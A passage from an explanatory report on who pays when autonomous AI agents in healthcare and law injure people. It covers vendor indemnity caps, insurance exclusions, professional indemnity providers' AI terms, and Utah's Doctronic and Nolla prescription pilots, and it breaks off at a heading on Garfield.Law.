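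Most software contracts also cap the vendor's total liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for an agent that renews prescriptions, and the developer has promised to indemnify the hospital for injuries caused by the software, up to one year's fees. The agent makes a mistake that injures a patient, who wins $2 million from the hospital. The developer owes the hospital only $200,000, even if everyone agrees that the software was entirely to blame. The hospital and its insurer pay the other $1.8 million. If the hospital has a deductible of $100,000 and a high enough policy limit, the insurer pays $1.7 million. If the limit is only $1 million, the hospital pays $800,000 itself.

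Other contracts would divide the same $2 million differently, assuming that the software was at fault and that everyone can pay what they owe:

| Term in the contract | Developer pays | Hospital and its insurer pay |
|---|---|---|
| Developer indemnifies hospital, no cap | $2 million | Nothing |
| Developer indemnifies hospital, capped at $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Developer indemnifies hospital, capped at one year's fees | $200,000 | $1.8 million |
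| Hospital indemnifies developer, no cap | Nothing | $2 million |

In the last row the hospital pays even if the patient sued only the developer.

A cap on the developer's indemnity limits how much the hospital can recover from the developer, but it doesn't limit the patient's own claim. If she sues the developer directly and proves that the agent was defective, the developer owes her the full award. A hospital with a capped indemnity therefore has a reason to want her to sue the developer as well.

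The cap also costs the hospital's insurer money. An insurer that has paid a claim normally takes over the policyholder's right to recover from others (subrogation), but it can recover no more than the policyholder could have. So an insurer has good reason to read a hospital's AI contracts before setting a premium.

OpenAI's 2024 terms of use for ChatGPT and its other consumer services required business users to indemnify OpenAI against other people's claims "arising out of or relating to" their use of the services. The terms limited OpenAI's own liability to $100 or the user's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. A large hospital would negotiate its own contract, but a doctor who opened an ordinary account had to accept the standard terms.

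The AI institute Stanford HAI (2024) recommends that healthcare organisations negotiate licences carefully to reduce their liability risk. The terms a hospital can get depend on its bargaining power. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* warns that vendors may resist a broad indemnity, especially where they use a customer's data to improve models for other clients. It also advises the parties to deal expressly with claims about algorithmic bias, which a clause written for ordinary software might miss.

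### Disclaimers of clinical use

Many developers state that their software does not give medical advice and that a clinician must check its output. OpenAI's 2024 terms prohibited users from using output about a person to make medical or legal decisions about them. Such a disclaimer cannot remove a patient's right to sue, but it may lead a court to find that the developer never took on responsibility for treatment. The developer in the Alabama heart screening case escaped liability on roughly this basis.

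Disclaimers also give developers a defence against their own customers. If the contract requires a clinician to review every output and the hospital skips the review, the developer can refuse to indemnify the hospital. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece on a website for doctors, says the terms of service in effect list the checks, records and supervision the vendor expects, and that most clinicians click past them. A patient's lawyer may use those terms to ask a doctor why she skipped a check she had agreed to make.

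A clause of this kind makes little sense for an autonomous agent. A developer that sells software to renew prescriptions without a doctor cannot sensibly require a doctor to approve each renewal. If the developer copies the clause from an older product's contract, the hospital breaches its own contract by using the agent as advertised. A judge might refuse to let the developer rely on the clause, but the hospital would be unwise to count on that.

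### Cover under another party's policy

If a hospital doubts that a small developer could pay even what it has promised, the hospital can ask to be added to the developer's liability policy as an additional insured, usually by endorsement. The hospital can then claim directly from the developer's insurer if a patient sues over the agent, even if the developer has gone out of business. A certificate of insurance is much weaker, because it only shows that the developer had a policy on the day the insurer or broker issued the certificate.

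A hospital named as an additional insured usually shares one policy limit with the developer, and perhaps with dozens of other hospitals, so a faulty update that injures patients in several places could use up the limit before the hospital makes its claim. Many technology errors and omissions policies are claims-made, so the developer has to keep renewing the policy after the contract ends to cover later claims.

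Joining another company's policy as an additional insured can also remove cover for disputes between the two. A medical malpractice policy summarised by Kennco, an Irish insurance business, excludes "claims between insureds". If a developer's policy had the same exclusion, and a hospital joined the policy and later sued the developer for a faulty agent, the developer might have no cover for the claim.

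### Promises that insurance may not cover

The malpractice policy in Kennco's summary also excludes "liability that the insured assumes under a contract or agreement". Many liability policies have a similar exclusion. Insurers price a doctor's policy on the chance that she will be negligent. They don't want her to extend the policy to other people's mistakes by signing a contract they have never seen.

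Suppose a doctor in a small practice accepts terms that require her to indemnify a developer for every claim arising from her use of its software. The software misreads a test result, and the patient sues only the developer, which settles for $600,000 and asks the doctor to reimburse it. A court would have put a quarter of the blame on her for not checking the result, so she would have owed $150,000 even without the contract. Her insurer may pay that part, because policies that exclude liability assumed by contract often make an exception for liability that would exist anyway. She owes the other $450,000 only because she accepted the terms, so the exclusion applies and she must pay it herself. If she was not careless, the whole $600,000 is uninsured.

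Even without the exclusion, the doctor might not be covered. The policy Kennco summarises covers injury to patients from the insured's own "negligent act, error or omission", and a debt that arises from somebody else's error may fall outside that. Some insurers will cover particular contracts by endorsement, but the doctor has to ask before she signs.

The exclusion for liability assumed by contract also matters to a hospital that receives an indemnity from a developer. If the developer's policy contains it, the indemnity is worth only what the developer can pay from its own assets. A young company may have too few assets to pay a judgment, so its uncapped indemnity may be worth less than a capped one from a company with suitable insurance.

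### The dispute over who controls agents

Large hospitals and the leading AI laboratories were still arguing about these terms in late 2026. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told a Newsweek conference the standoff was over who would "be responsible and control the agents". Hospitals told his organisation that they were deeply concerned about agents in high-risk uses, particularly that an agent might act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information.

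Control and liability are hard to separate. A laboratory that hosts the model can change it overnight, and only its staff may know what changed. The hospital decides which records the agent can open, which patients it sees and whether it can send a prescription without approval. Each side would like the power to prevent accidents without paying for all of them. If either side insists on keeping its control, the other can reasonably ask it to pay for the resulting mistakes, which would be bad updates for the laboratory and configuration errors for the hospital.

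Anderson thought technology companies might begin to share the liability that hospitals now bear. His reasons were that Utah was considering such an arrangement and that Doctronic, which was testing AI prescription renewals there, had obtained malpractice insurance. His remarks are evidence of what hospitals fear, but he named no hospital or laboratory in the dispute and gave no contract terms, so it is hard to tell how much the two sides disagree.

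### The American Medical Association's position

Doctors have their own objection to these contracts. In 2018 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, committed only to exploring questions of liability for medical AI, according to an AMA document that reprints its policies. By 2023 its president, Jesse Ehrenfeld, was objecting to federal efforts to hold doctors liable, as AAPM's *AMA President Criticizes Federal Efforts to Hold Doctors Liable for AI Shortfalls* (2023) reports.

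On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a brief on liability that would assign responsibility according to who has the authority, information and ability to prevent the harm. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the brief gives distinct responsibilities to developers, the organisations that deploy their tools, and doctors. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control.

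The policy that the AMA adopted in November, which Bettelheim describes, is more specific about what it expects:

- Developers should disclose their products' limitations and performance data, and the law should make them carry adequate liability insurance.
- Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product.
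- Doctors should use the tools as intended, and the AMA wants legislation to protect those who do.

One of the AMA's examples is a system that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The doctor has the authority to reject the recommendation, but she may have no way to check what went into it and so may not know that she should. When an agent acts before any doctor sees the case, the doctor lacks both the authority to reject the decision and the information to judge it.

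*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the October brief also objects to vendor indemnification clauses. The objection follows from the AMA's test. If a developer knows most about a flaw and is best able to fix it, an indemnity from the doctor makes the wrong person pay and weakens the developer's reason to fix it. This argument is strongest for individual doctors who click to accept standard terms, and weaker for a hospital group whose lawyers negotiated the clause and may have got a lower price in return.

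### The case for the developers and the hospitals

Developers can reply that a hospital may connect the agent to badly kept medical records, or use it on kinds of patients it was never tested on. They can also argue that liability should be related to price. Suppose the agent causes one $2 million injury a year for every thousand hospitals that use it. The expected cost is $2,000 a year per hospital, or 1% of the $200,000 fee. A developer that trusted this figure could accept full liability and charge slightly more.

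No developer has enough years of claims data to trust such a figure, and many injuries could happen at once. If a faulty update injured one patient in each of a hundred hospitals, the developer would owe $200 million without the caps and $20 million with them. A small company could not survive a correlated loss like this, so it may be unable to afford to sell to hospitals without a cap.

Under the caps, the hospitals and their malpractice insurers have to pay the other $180 million, and one insurer may cover many of the affected hospitals. Unlike them, the developer could have prevented the faulty update, and a cap makes it less costly for the developer to skip a test. This seems a good reason to hold developers liable for their updates up to a much higher cap, backed by insurance, even if hospitals remain liable for how they set the agent up.

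Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how AI systems perform, because many of the systems are too opaque for a hospital to find the flaws. AdvaMed, the trade group for American device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals and doctors both want developers to take on this responsibility, but they disagree about tools that a hospital orders its doctors to use, because the American Medical Association would then hold the hospital responsible too.

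Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are increasingly holding the companies that design, train and deploy AI responsible for what it does. If he is right, developers will have more to gain from contracts that pass the cost back to their customers. A contract that divides liability by cause also requires evidence of the cause. Without a record of the model version, the data it received and the permissions the hospital had set, the two sides could spend more arguing about a $2 million claim than the $200,000 the developer had agreed to pay.

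## What do indemnity providers require of clinicians and lawyers who use AI?

A doctor who accepts a developer's contract also needs to know whether her own indemnity covers what the software does. Indemnity providers have published a great deal about AI, but most of it is advice that does not determine whether they would pay a claim.

An AI scribe is a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical record. If an insurer's newsletter recommends asking patients for consent to its use and a doctor forgets, the insurer must still pay any claim that falls within her policy. If the policy makes consent a condition of cover, the insurer may be able to refuse to pay. If the application form asked whether she used a scribe and she wrongly answered no, the insurer may be able to reduce or cancel her cover.

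### Terms of cover that mention AI

Of the providers discussed here, the Medical Protection Society, one of the three British defence bodies, sets the clearest limit on autonomous agents. Its *New position* (2025, last updated April 2026) offers help with matters involving AI only if "a human remains as the decision maker". It excludes "fully autonomous" systems, meaning those where a clinician does not keep oversight or final authority over decisions. The doctor named on Anna's prescription never saw her case, so he could not count on the society's help.

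The society also requires members to use AI only within their own specialty or expertise, so a GP could not rely on it to provide treatment she would not normally offer. Members must follow local law and national guidance on AI, and should have a policy on when to ask patients for consent. A member who uses AI to prepare an expert report must tell the solicitor who commissioned the report.

Some of this wording is hard to apply. A doctor who checks a sample of the prescriptions an AI agent renews each week arguably keeps oversight, but does not decide whether a particular patient gets her tablets. The requirement that a human make the decisions suggests that the society would not help that doctor. The society also excludes product liability claims, including any that arise from the "failure, defects, or technical limitations" of an AI system. Almost any AI mistake fits that description. The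 society presumably means to exclude claims about the product but still help a doctor accused of failing to notice the mistake, because otherwise its offer would be worth little.

Dental Protection, the society's dental arm, states that help is discretionary even for a member who meets every condition. The society once called its AI text an underwriting policy, as in Medical Protection's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and robotics in healthcare underwriting policy*, but now calls it a position. Under either name, the text gives members a good idea of how the society will use its discretion.

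OMIC, an American insurer of eye doctors, has instead introduced affirmative AI cover. Its *Coverage enhancements coming in 2026* (2025) announced that from 1 January 2026 the policy would specifically cover "the use of artificial intelligence tools in the provision of direct patient treatment" for all policyholders, whatever their renewal date. OMIC's *2024 Policy Booklet* (2024) covered only claims from "professional services incidents", so a doctor might have had to argue that an AI mistake was one. The new wording suits an ophthalmologist who uses a program to read a retinal scan, but it is less clear that a doctor is using a tool when the program examines and treats the patient without her.

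The Doctors Company, a large American malpractice insurer, had no AI exclusion in October 2025. Its chief operating officer, Deepika Srivastava, said in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025) that it would defend and "potentially indemnify" a doctor if AI played a role in a claim. She said some other insurers were introducing endorsements or specialised cover for practices that rely very heavily on AI. The Doctors Company's *Artificial Intelligence Resources* mentions its merger with ProAssurance, another malpractice insurer, which extends her assurance to more doctors. But an executive's remarks are not policy terms, and a policy without an AI exclusion still covers only claims that fall within its basic scope of cover. Malpractice insurers have been more cautious about AI exclusions than general business insurers, which began adding them in 2026, according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage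 Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026).

NHS Resolution, which runs the public indemnity schemes in England, offers the broadest cover. Its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* confirms that the schemes cover negligence claims over NHS care that involves AI, including pilot projects. They also cover staff who use AI in ways their employer has not approved, as long as the staff are treating NHS patients as part of their job. The schemes would not pay to defend a criminal charge of gross negligence after a wilful breach of the employer's rules. Patients benefit from the broad cover because their compensation does not depend on whether a hospital followed its own procedures. However, it also means that NHS Resolution cannot enforce its advice on AI by threatening to withhold cover.

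### Policies written for a named human

A policy that doesn't mention AI may still fail to cover an AI agent's mistakes. Gallozzi and Myers (2023), in *AI Brings New Insurance Concerns For Healthcare Providers*, warned that insurers were likely to argue that traditional policies cover errors by humans, not algorithms. They advised healthcare organisations to check whether their policy's definition of "insured" covers the whole organisation or only lists certain types of individual.

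The cover clauses, exclusions and definitions in the 2026 *Member Handbook* of MIPS, an Australian mutual for doctors and dentists, do not mention AI. Suppose a GP in Melbourne runs her own practice and lets an AI agent renew prescriptions. The agent renews a drug that it should have stopped, and the injured patient sues her. Without a definition that addresses AI, her cover depends on how a court would read several parts of the policy.

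- The insured person. MIPS covers the practitioner named on the member's statement. The patient has sued the GP herself, so it does not matter that the agent is uninsured.
- The service. MIPS defines healthcare to include any treatment, advice or service "provided for the physical or mental health of a Patient". This part of the definition does not require a human to provide it, so an agent's renewal could count.
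- The GP's own part. The claim has to arise from, or in connection with, her own provision of healthcare. She can show this easily if she has treated the patient for years and gave the agent one task. She will find it much harder if the patient has only ever dealt with the agent.
- Other people's work. The policy covers a sole practitioner for healthcare that her staff provide, and covers members who supervise "another person". It defines a member of staff as a person she employs. The GP could probably rely on these clauses if a nurse had made the mistake, but software is not a person.

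Other policies have similar wording. The *Summary of features* (2025) from Avant, which insures more than half of Australia's doctors, describes cover for claims arising from healthcare services "you provide as a medical practitioner".

None of this wording requires the doctor to have reviewed the decision that caused the injury. The GP's claim fits the policy best if the patient accuses her of choosing the agent carelessly or failing to monitor it, since those would be her own mistakes. MIPS might reply that choosing software is a business decision, not healthcare. Its policy excludes claims arising from a member's role as the director or principal of a business, so a doctor who owns her practice may face this argument more often than one who works in someone else's.

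Several exclusions written for other purposes could also affect agents. For example, when a doctor treats a patient remotely without seeing or speaking to them in real time, MIPS covers the care only if the patient already has a real-time clinical relationship with the doctor or a colleague at the practice, except in a few specialties such as radiology and dermatology. An agent that prescribes to new patients based on a typed questionnaire would probably not meet this condition. MIPS relaxed the rule slightly in July 2026 by dropping a requirement for the capability to see or hear the patient in real time (MIPS, *Notice of Change*, 2026).

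The policy also excludes services provided to a technology company unless MIPS agrees in writing, so a doctor who lends her name to a developer's prescribing service may need that agreement to be covered. Another exclusion applies when members use a product they created themselves. A GP who builds her own triage program with an AI coding assistant may therefore have no cover for using it on patients.

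The broadest of these exclusions is for "cyber incidents". MIPS defines them to include any error in the use or operation of software, whoever owns it, and excludes civil claims that arise from them even indirectly. Read literally, this would exclude a claim over an AI scribe that recorded the wrong dose. Yet MIPS's *AI scribes medicolegal issues* says the policy has no specific exclusion for AI scribes, though its other terms still apply. A court would probably not read the cyber exclusion literally, because doctors now use software for most of their work and would be left with very little cover. But a doctor who plans to use an agent would be safer asking MIPS to confirm her cover in writing.

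The need to name a human decision-maker is less of a problem when the policy covers an organisation. NHS hospitals are themselves members of the public scheme, so a patient who sues one does not have to identify a clinician who made the decision. She still has to prove negligence, which involves the same difficulties Anna would face. NHS Resolution recognises that some systems make decisions without direct human oversight, but it tells hospitals to treat AI as support for clinical judgement "unless explicitly authorised otherwise".

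### Law firms

English solicitors are in much the same position as NHS hospitals because their compulsory policy insures the firm. If a firm's agent misses a filing deadline and the client sues, the policy covers the claim whether or not a solicitor checked the agent's work. The minimum terms do not let insurers exclude AI, so an insurer that wants firms to supervise their agents has to raise this before it sells the policy.

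American lawyers' cover is often less certain, because many of their policies insure only services that a lawyer performs as a lawyer. A lawyer who lets an AI agent advise clients unsupervised could face the same argument as the GP in Melbourne.

### Questions on application forms

Underwriters were beginning to ask about AI on insurance applications by December 2023, according to Gallozzi and Myers. They warned that a large health system might struggle to answer, because its managers may not know which departments are developing AI tools. If a member's answers are misleading or incomplete, MIPS may cancel the membership or treat it as if it never existed.

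Forms for individual doctors still concentrate on older risks. MIPS requires members to answer questions about their registration, the healthcare they provide, their billings, their qualifications, any supervision they need and any indemnity from their employer. Its handbook does not list AI among these subjects, although the list is not exhaustive. The checklist in OMIC's *Physician & Entity Application* (2025) includes a curriculum vitae, ten years of claims history and a supplementary form for doctors who screen or treat premature babies for a retinal disease. OMIC could use a similar form to ask about autonomous agents, but the June 2025 checklist did not include one.

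MIPS has a stronger power that applies whether or not AI is involved. Members must agree to stop a procedure or treatment if MIPS decides that it poses an unreasonable risk of an incident. They have at most 14 days to comply, and those who continue may lose their cover or membership. MIPS could probably use this power to make a doctor switch off a prescribing agent without changing its policy wording. Doctors in Australia must have indemnity to practise, so such an order would have much the same effect as one from a regulator. There is no sign that MIPS has used the power in this way.

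### What providers advise

Most of the guidance concerns scribes and assumes that a clinician will read the AI's output. In *AI in Primary Care*, Murray and Hunchak (2025), two doctors employed by the CMPA, told Canadian family doctors to assume that any AI recommendation is biased and to double-check it, because they are ultimately responsible for the patient's care. One study they presented found errors in 93% of AI chart summaries, mostly omissions, which a busy doctor can easily miss.

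*The medico-legal lens on AI use by Canadian physicians* (CMPA, 2024) sorts AI tools by how much they could affect a patient and how independently they operate. Scribes and appointment systems rank low on both measures, while mental health chatbots and robot-assisted surgery rank high on both. The paper suggests that doctors reduce the risk by making tools less autonomous and adding human decisions at one or more points in a patient's care. This is sensible advice for a tool that works poorly alone, but it is less helpful to a clinic with good evidence that its agent makes fewer mistakes than its doctors, because the scale treats autonomy itself as a source of risk.

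American insurers have given more detailed advice about consent. ProAssurance's *AI in Healthcare* (2025) recommends that patients sign a detailed form explaining how the scribe works and what it keeps, and that doctors also ask for verbal consent at every visit. In some states the law requires everyone in a conversation to consent to a recording. *AI Scribes* (2024), a presentation by the American insurer Curi, also advises getting written consent before recording. NHS Resolution is less prescriptive and tells hospitals to document consent where they need it.

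Providers disagree more sharply about which records to keep. NHS Resolution wants hospitals to know which version of which tool was in use at any given time, and to document why clinicians followed or overrode its recommendations. ProAssurance sees "scant justification" for keeping a scribe's audio once the doctor has added an accurate note to the medical record. It reasons that a patient's lawyer can demand the recording and use even a small inconsistency to attack the whole record.

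Advice to delete an AI scribe's recordings could make a doctor easier to defend without making patients safer. A recording might reveal that the scribe regularly leaves out side effects, or prove that the doctor gave a warning the patient has forgotten. Protecting patients' privacy is a reasonable argument for deletion. But the case for keeping records is much stronger for an autonomous agent than for a scribe, because no doctor was present to remember what happened. If the company deletes the exchange, it may destroy the only detailed evidence of why the agent acted.

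Providers rarely tell doctors which product to buy, and MIPS declines to endorse any. ProAssurance's *The Future of Healthcare* (2026) suggests that practices start with administrative uses such as scheduling, check that a product's training data represents their patients, and have a lawyer review a written contract. MedPro, another American malpractice insurer, warns practices to look for indemnity clauses that shift liability to them.

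Avant has a commercial interest in the choice because a related business, Avant Practice Solutions, sells a scribe called VoiceBox. RACGP's *The benefits of AI medical scribes*, a promotional article, recommends VoiceBox partly because of Avant's reputation as Australia's largest medical indemnity insurer. Avant would know a lot about how doctors use the product, which could help it prevent claims. But it would also find it awkward to warn members against scribes or to publish evidence that VoiceBox causes mistakes.

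Advice about reporting comes closest to a binding duty. NHS Resolution asks hospitals to report possible claims involving AI early, because such claims are relatively new to it. The CMPA suggests that doctors report safety incidents to developers and regulators where appropriate, as well as to patients. Under a general condition, MIPS members must notify it as soon as practicable of anything that could lead to a claim. A Melbourne GP who discovers that her AI agent has been renewing prescriptions at the wrong dose therefore has to tell MIPS without waiting for a complaint, or she may lose cover for the resulting claims.

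A doctor can usually ignore the rest of an insurer's guidance on AI without breaching her policy. The Doctors Company's *AI Scribe Risk Mitigation Checklist for Practices and Clinicians*, for example, states that its guidelines are not rules. Newsletters can also be a poor guide to an insurer's position. The introduction to ProAssurance's May 2025 issue warns that traditional malpractice policies may not adequately cover AI mistakes, but according to the newsletter, an AI program wrote that introduction.

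### Doctors' concerns and the evidence on claims

In a 2022 survey by the American Medical Association, doctors' top concern about AI tools was whether their malpractice insurance would cover them. Gallozzi and Myers, who describe the survey, don't give its sample size. Most insurers had not yet addressed the subject, so the survey may overstate how worried doctors are now.

The CMPA has published more detailed evidence from its advice line, which is open to about 95% of practising doctors in Canada. *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* (Mostafapour, 2026) covers requests the line received between March 2023 and February 2025. Of 12,135 cases, 275 concerned technology and only 46 (about 0.4%) were mainly about AI. Family doctors accounted for 40 of the 46.

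Many of the doctors asked about scribes and other administrative uses of AI, including whether they needed a patient's consent, who owned the data, and whether a vendor's indemnity would protect them if the AI made a mistake. Some had built AI tools themselves and asked whether using them could create legal liability. In Australia, the MIPS exclusion for products that members create could apply to those doctors.

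These figures measure how often doctors sought advice, not how often patients were injured or made a claim. They are also a poor measure of concern about AI. The CMPA recorded 22 AI cases in the last ten months of 2023 and 24 in all of 2024, a slight fall in the monthly rate, and none in the first two months of 2025. Doctors may have become more comfortable with scribes or found answers in published guidance. The study would also have missed any AI questions that CMPA staff did not file under technology.

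No provider discussed here is known to have refused to cover a clinician or law firm, or changed its price, because of AI. Medical Protection has ruled out help with fully autonomous systems, but no published case shows it refusing to help a member on that ground. OMIC's announcement of its new AI cover mentions no extra premium. MIPS sets its fees mainly by a doctor's type of work, billings, location and claims history, and its handbook does not list AI among the factors. A GP who lets an agent renew hundreds of prescriptions a week may therefore pay the same as a colleague who reviews every one herself.

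## What have autonomous professional services been allowed to do, and what part did insurance play?

A few AI services have official permission to do work that normally requires a professional licence. The best documented is run by Doctronic, an American telehealth company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah. Doctronic negotiated its limits with state officials, and nothing published so far shows that an insurer set any of them. Garfield.Law, an English law firm built around AI, could not have opened without insurance, but its known limits also came from the firm and its regulator.

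### Doctronic's agreement with Utah

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend particular rules for a company that wants to test an AI service. The Office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. The signed text is the Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), despite its title.

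Doctronic's AI may renew a licensed clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. It may renew only the 192 drugs on an attached list (press reports often round the number to 190). They range from vitamin E and melatonin to apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners that can cause serious bleeding. Lisinopril and spironolactone, the two drugs in Anna's case, are on the list.

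The consultation is much like Anna's, with some further checks. The patient photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, an American electronic prescribing network, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It also asks about allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the patient should have had. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

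*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article listed by Stanford's AI institute, describes the arrangement as an exchange in which Doctronic accepts safety and privacy terms and the state agrees not to enforce some of its laws in three areas.

- Practising without a licence. The licensing division will not act against Doctronic because software authorised a renewal.
- Unprofessional conduct. The division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, provided that the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or with another clinician.
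- Telehealth rules. Among other things, the AI does not have to produce a medical record and make it available to the patient.

These waivers concern discipline, and the agreement leaves patients' right to sue intact. Anna could therefore still bring a claim against a named prescriber who is safe from discipline by the licensing division. The waiver on records might make her claim harder to prove. Doctronic has promised to log every decision and keep the logs available for review, but Anna may need a court order to see them.

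Utah cannot waive federal law. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that state and federal laws technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic therefore depends on federal restraint as well as on Utah's promise. The Office can also end the agreement at any time and for any reason, while an insurer usually has less freedom to end cover during a policy year.

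### How many renewals a doctor checks

The agreement reduces human review in three phases.

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal after the AI has issued it.
3. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

Fortune (2026) gave a different account in January, reporting that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and then a 10% sample. The signed agreement counts patients across all drugs. The drug list has nine classes, so counting by class could mean reviewing 2,250 renewals in advance. The published agreement's lower figures are better evidence of what the state required. The parties can amend the protocol in writing, and Doctronic may have accepted a stricter count after signing, but the published agreement contains no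 such amendment.

An overall count provides very little testing of the less common drugs. Only 5 of the 192 drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients asked for every drug equally often, six or seven of the first 250 patients would be taking one of those five.

Even for common drugs, 250 patients is a small test. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous mistake for one patient in every 1,000. The first 250 patients would then have a 78% chance of including no such mistake, and the first 1,250 would have a 29% chance. Reviewing only a sample of renewals is an even weaker check. If the AI made ten dangerous mistakes in a month, doctors who reviewed a random 5% of renewals would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and doctors who reviewed 10% would miss all ten about 35% of the time.

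However, the state does not have to let Doctronic move on when it reaches patient 251. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety in each phase before the next begins. Their judgment of the results therefore matters more than the number of patients.

### Doctronic's malpractice policy

The agreement does not require Doctronic to carry malpractice insurance. It requires the company to have enough "financial resources" to run the service responsibly, but does not specify an amount. Doctronic must also hold the Office and the licensing division harmless from claims that arise from the pilot, which protects the state but not patients. Like other promises to bear someone else's losses, this one may be uninsured.

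Doctronic bought medical malpractice insurance anyway, which it mentions on its page *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*. The company told Marketplace that its AI malpractice policy was the first of its kind. Neither Doctronic nor the state appears to have published the insurer's name, the policy limits or the conditions of cover. The state's press release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), does not mention insurance.

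The missing terms make it hard to tell how well the policy would protect a patient. It might cover a renewal that no doctor saw, or only mistakes by Doctronic's doctors when they review the AI's work. All patients in the state might share a single coverage limit. Courts decide what legal standard applies to the AI, although Fortune also reported Doctronic's view that the policy ensures the AI is held to the same standard as a doctor. The insurer pays only if Doctronic is liable and the claim falls within the policy.

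The insurer may still have influenced the pilot. Doctronic wrote the review phases into its own proposal, possibly in part to satisfy an underwriter. The insurer may also have made the protocol a condition of cover, in which case Doctronic would risk its insurance as well as its permission by skipping a review. Both are guesses that could be checked against the policy.

Any underwriter would have needed more evidence than Doctronic's best-known statistic, the company's claim that its treatment plans match those of doctors 99.2% of the time. According to Doctronic's proposal to the state, that figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, not prescription renewals, and two of the company's founders co-wrote the study. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of the cases. Urgent-care consultations may well be harder than renewals, but the study did not test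 whether the AI detects when a patient who has taken a drug safely for years should stop.

### Results and objections

About three months after the launch, every renewal still needed a doctor's approval, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page with a progress report on the pilot. So although the state had announced an autonomous service, the AI was still only an adviser. The results at that stage were limited:

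- The Office had received two monthly reports and had heard of no serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public.
- When the AI and a doctor disagreed, the reported cases carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk.
- Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses. The Office thought that the safeguards substantially limited the danger to ordinary users.
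- The Office had no robust evidence of benefit. Patients and pharmacists had mentioned advantages such as round-the-clock service and support in several languages.

This is mildly encouraging evidence about an AI that doctors supervise closely. It cannot show how often patients would be injured without that supervision, because a doctor could catch the AI's mistakes before anyone took the tablets. The disagreement rate would be more useful to an insurer than the absence of injuries, since it suggests how much patients' safety depends on the doctors' review.

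Doctors objected while the pilot was still in this first phase. On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, complained to the state that it had learned of the agreement so late and recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day. It replied that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, that practising specialists had examined the plan before launch, and that the Office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory.

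The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, wrote to the board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) had already examined one possible safeguard, which was to require Doctronic to have access to the health record kept by a patient's regular doctor. Requiring access could reveal a diagnosis or test result that the patient forgot to mention, but it would shut out patients whose records the company could not obtain. A malpractice insurer would have an obvious interest in this question, but the public dispute was between the state and the doctors.

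### Nolla's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah allowed a second company, Nolla Health, to use AI to start new prescriptions, which Doctronic's AI cannot do. Nolla's permission is otherwise narrower, covering only acne and a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of review. Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, check decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then check a weekly sample.

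Nolla leaves the closest supervision after 100 patients, compared with Doctronic's 250. That seems reasonable, because a badly chosen acne cream may cause a rash, while a badly judged renewal of a blood thinner can kill. But Nolla's AI has to make a diagnosis, and nobody has already examined the patient and chosen the drug.

The state also gave Nolla's patients more legal protection than Doctronic's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of use to exclude or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, and requires the company to submit those terms to the Office before launch. The Doctronic agreement preserves patients' right to sue but has no such ban. The state's ban increases the risk an insurer would take on and makes Nolla more expensive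 to insure, because the insurer cannot rely on a waiver that patients clicked through.

A third company, the virtual clinic Legion Health, plans a Utah pilot in which AI would renew some psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients (Constantin, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*, 2026). The pilot may soon test the state's approach on riskier drugs.

### Garfield.Law in England

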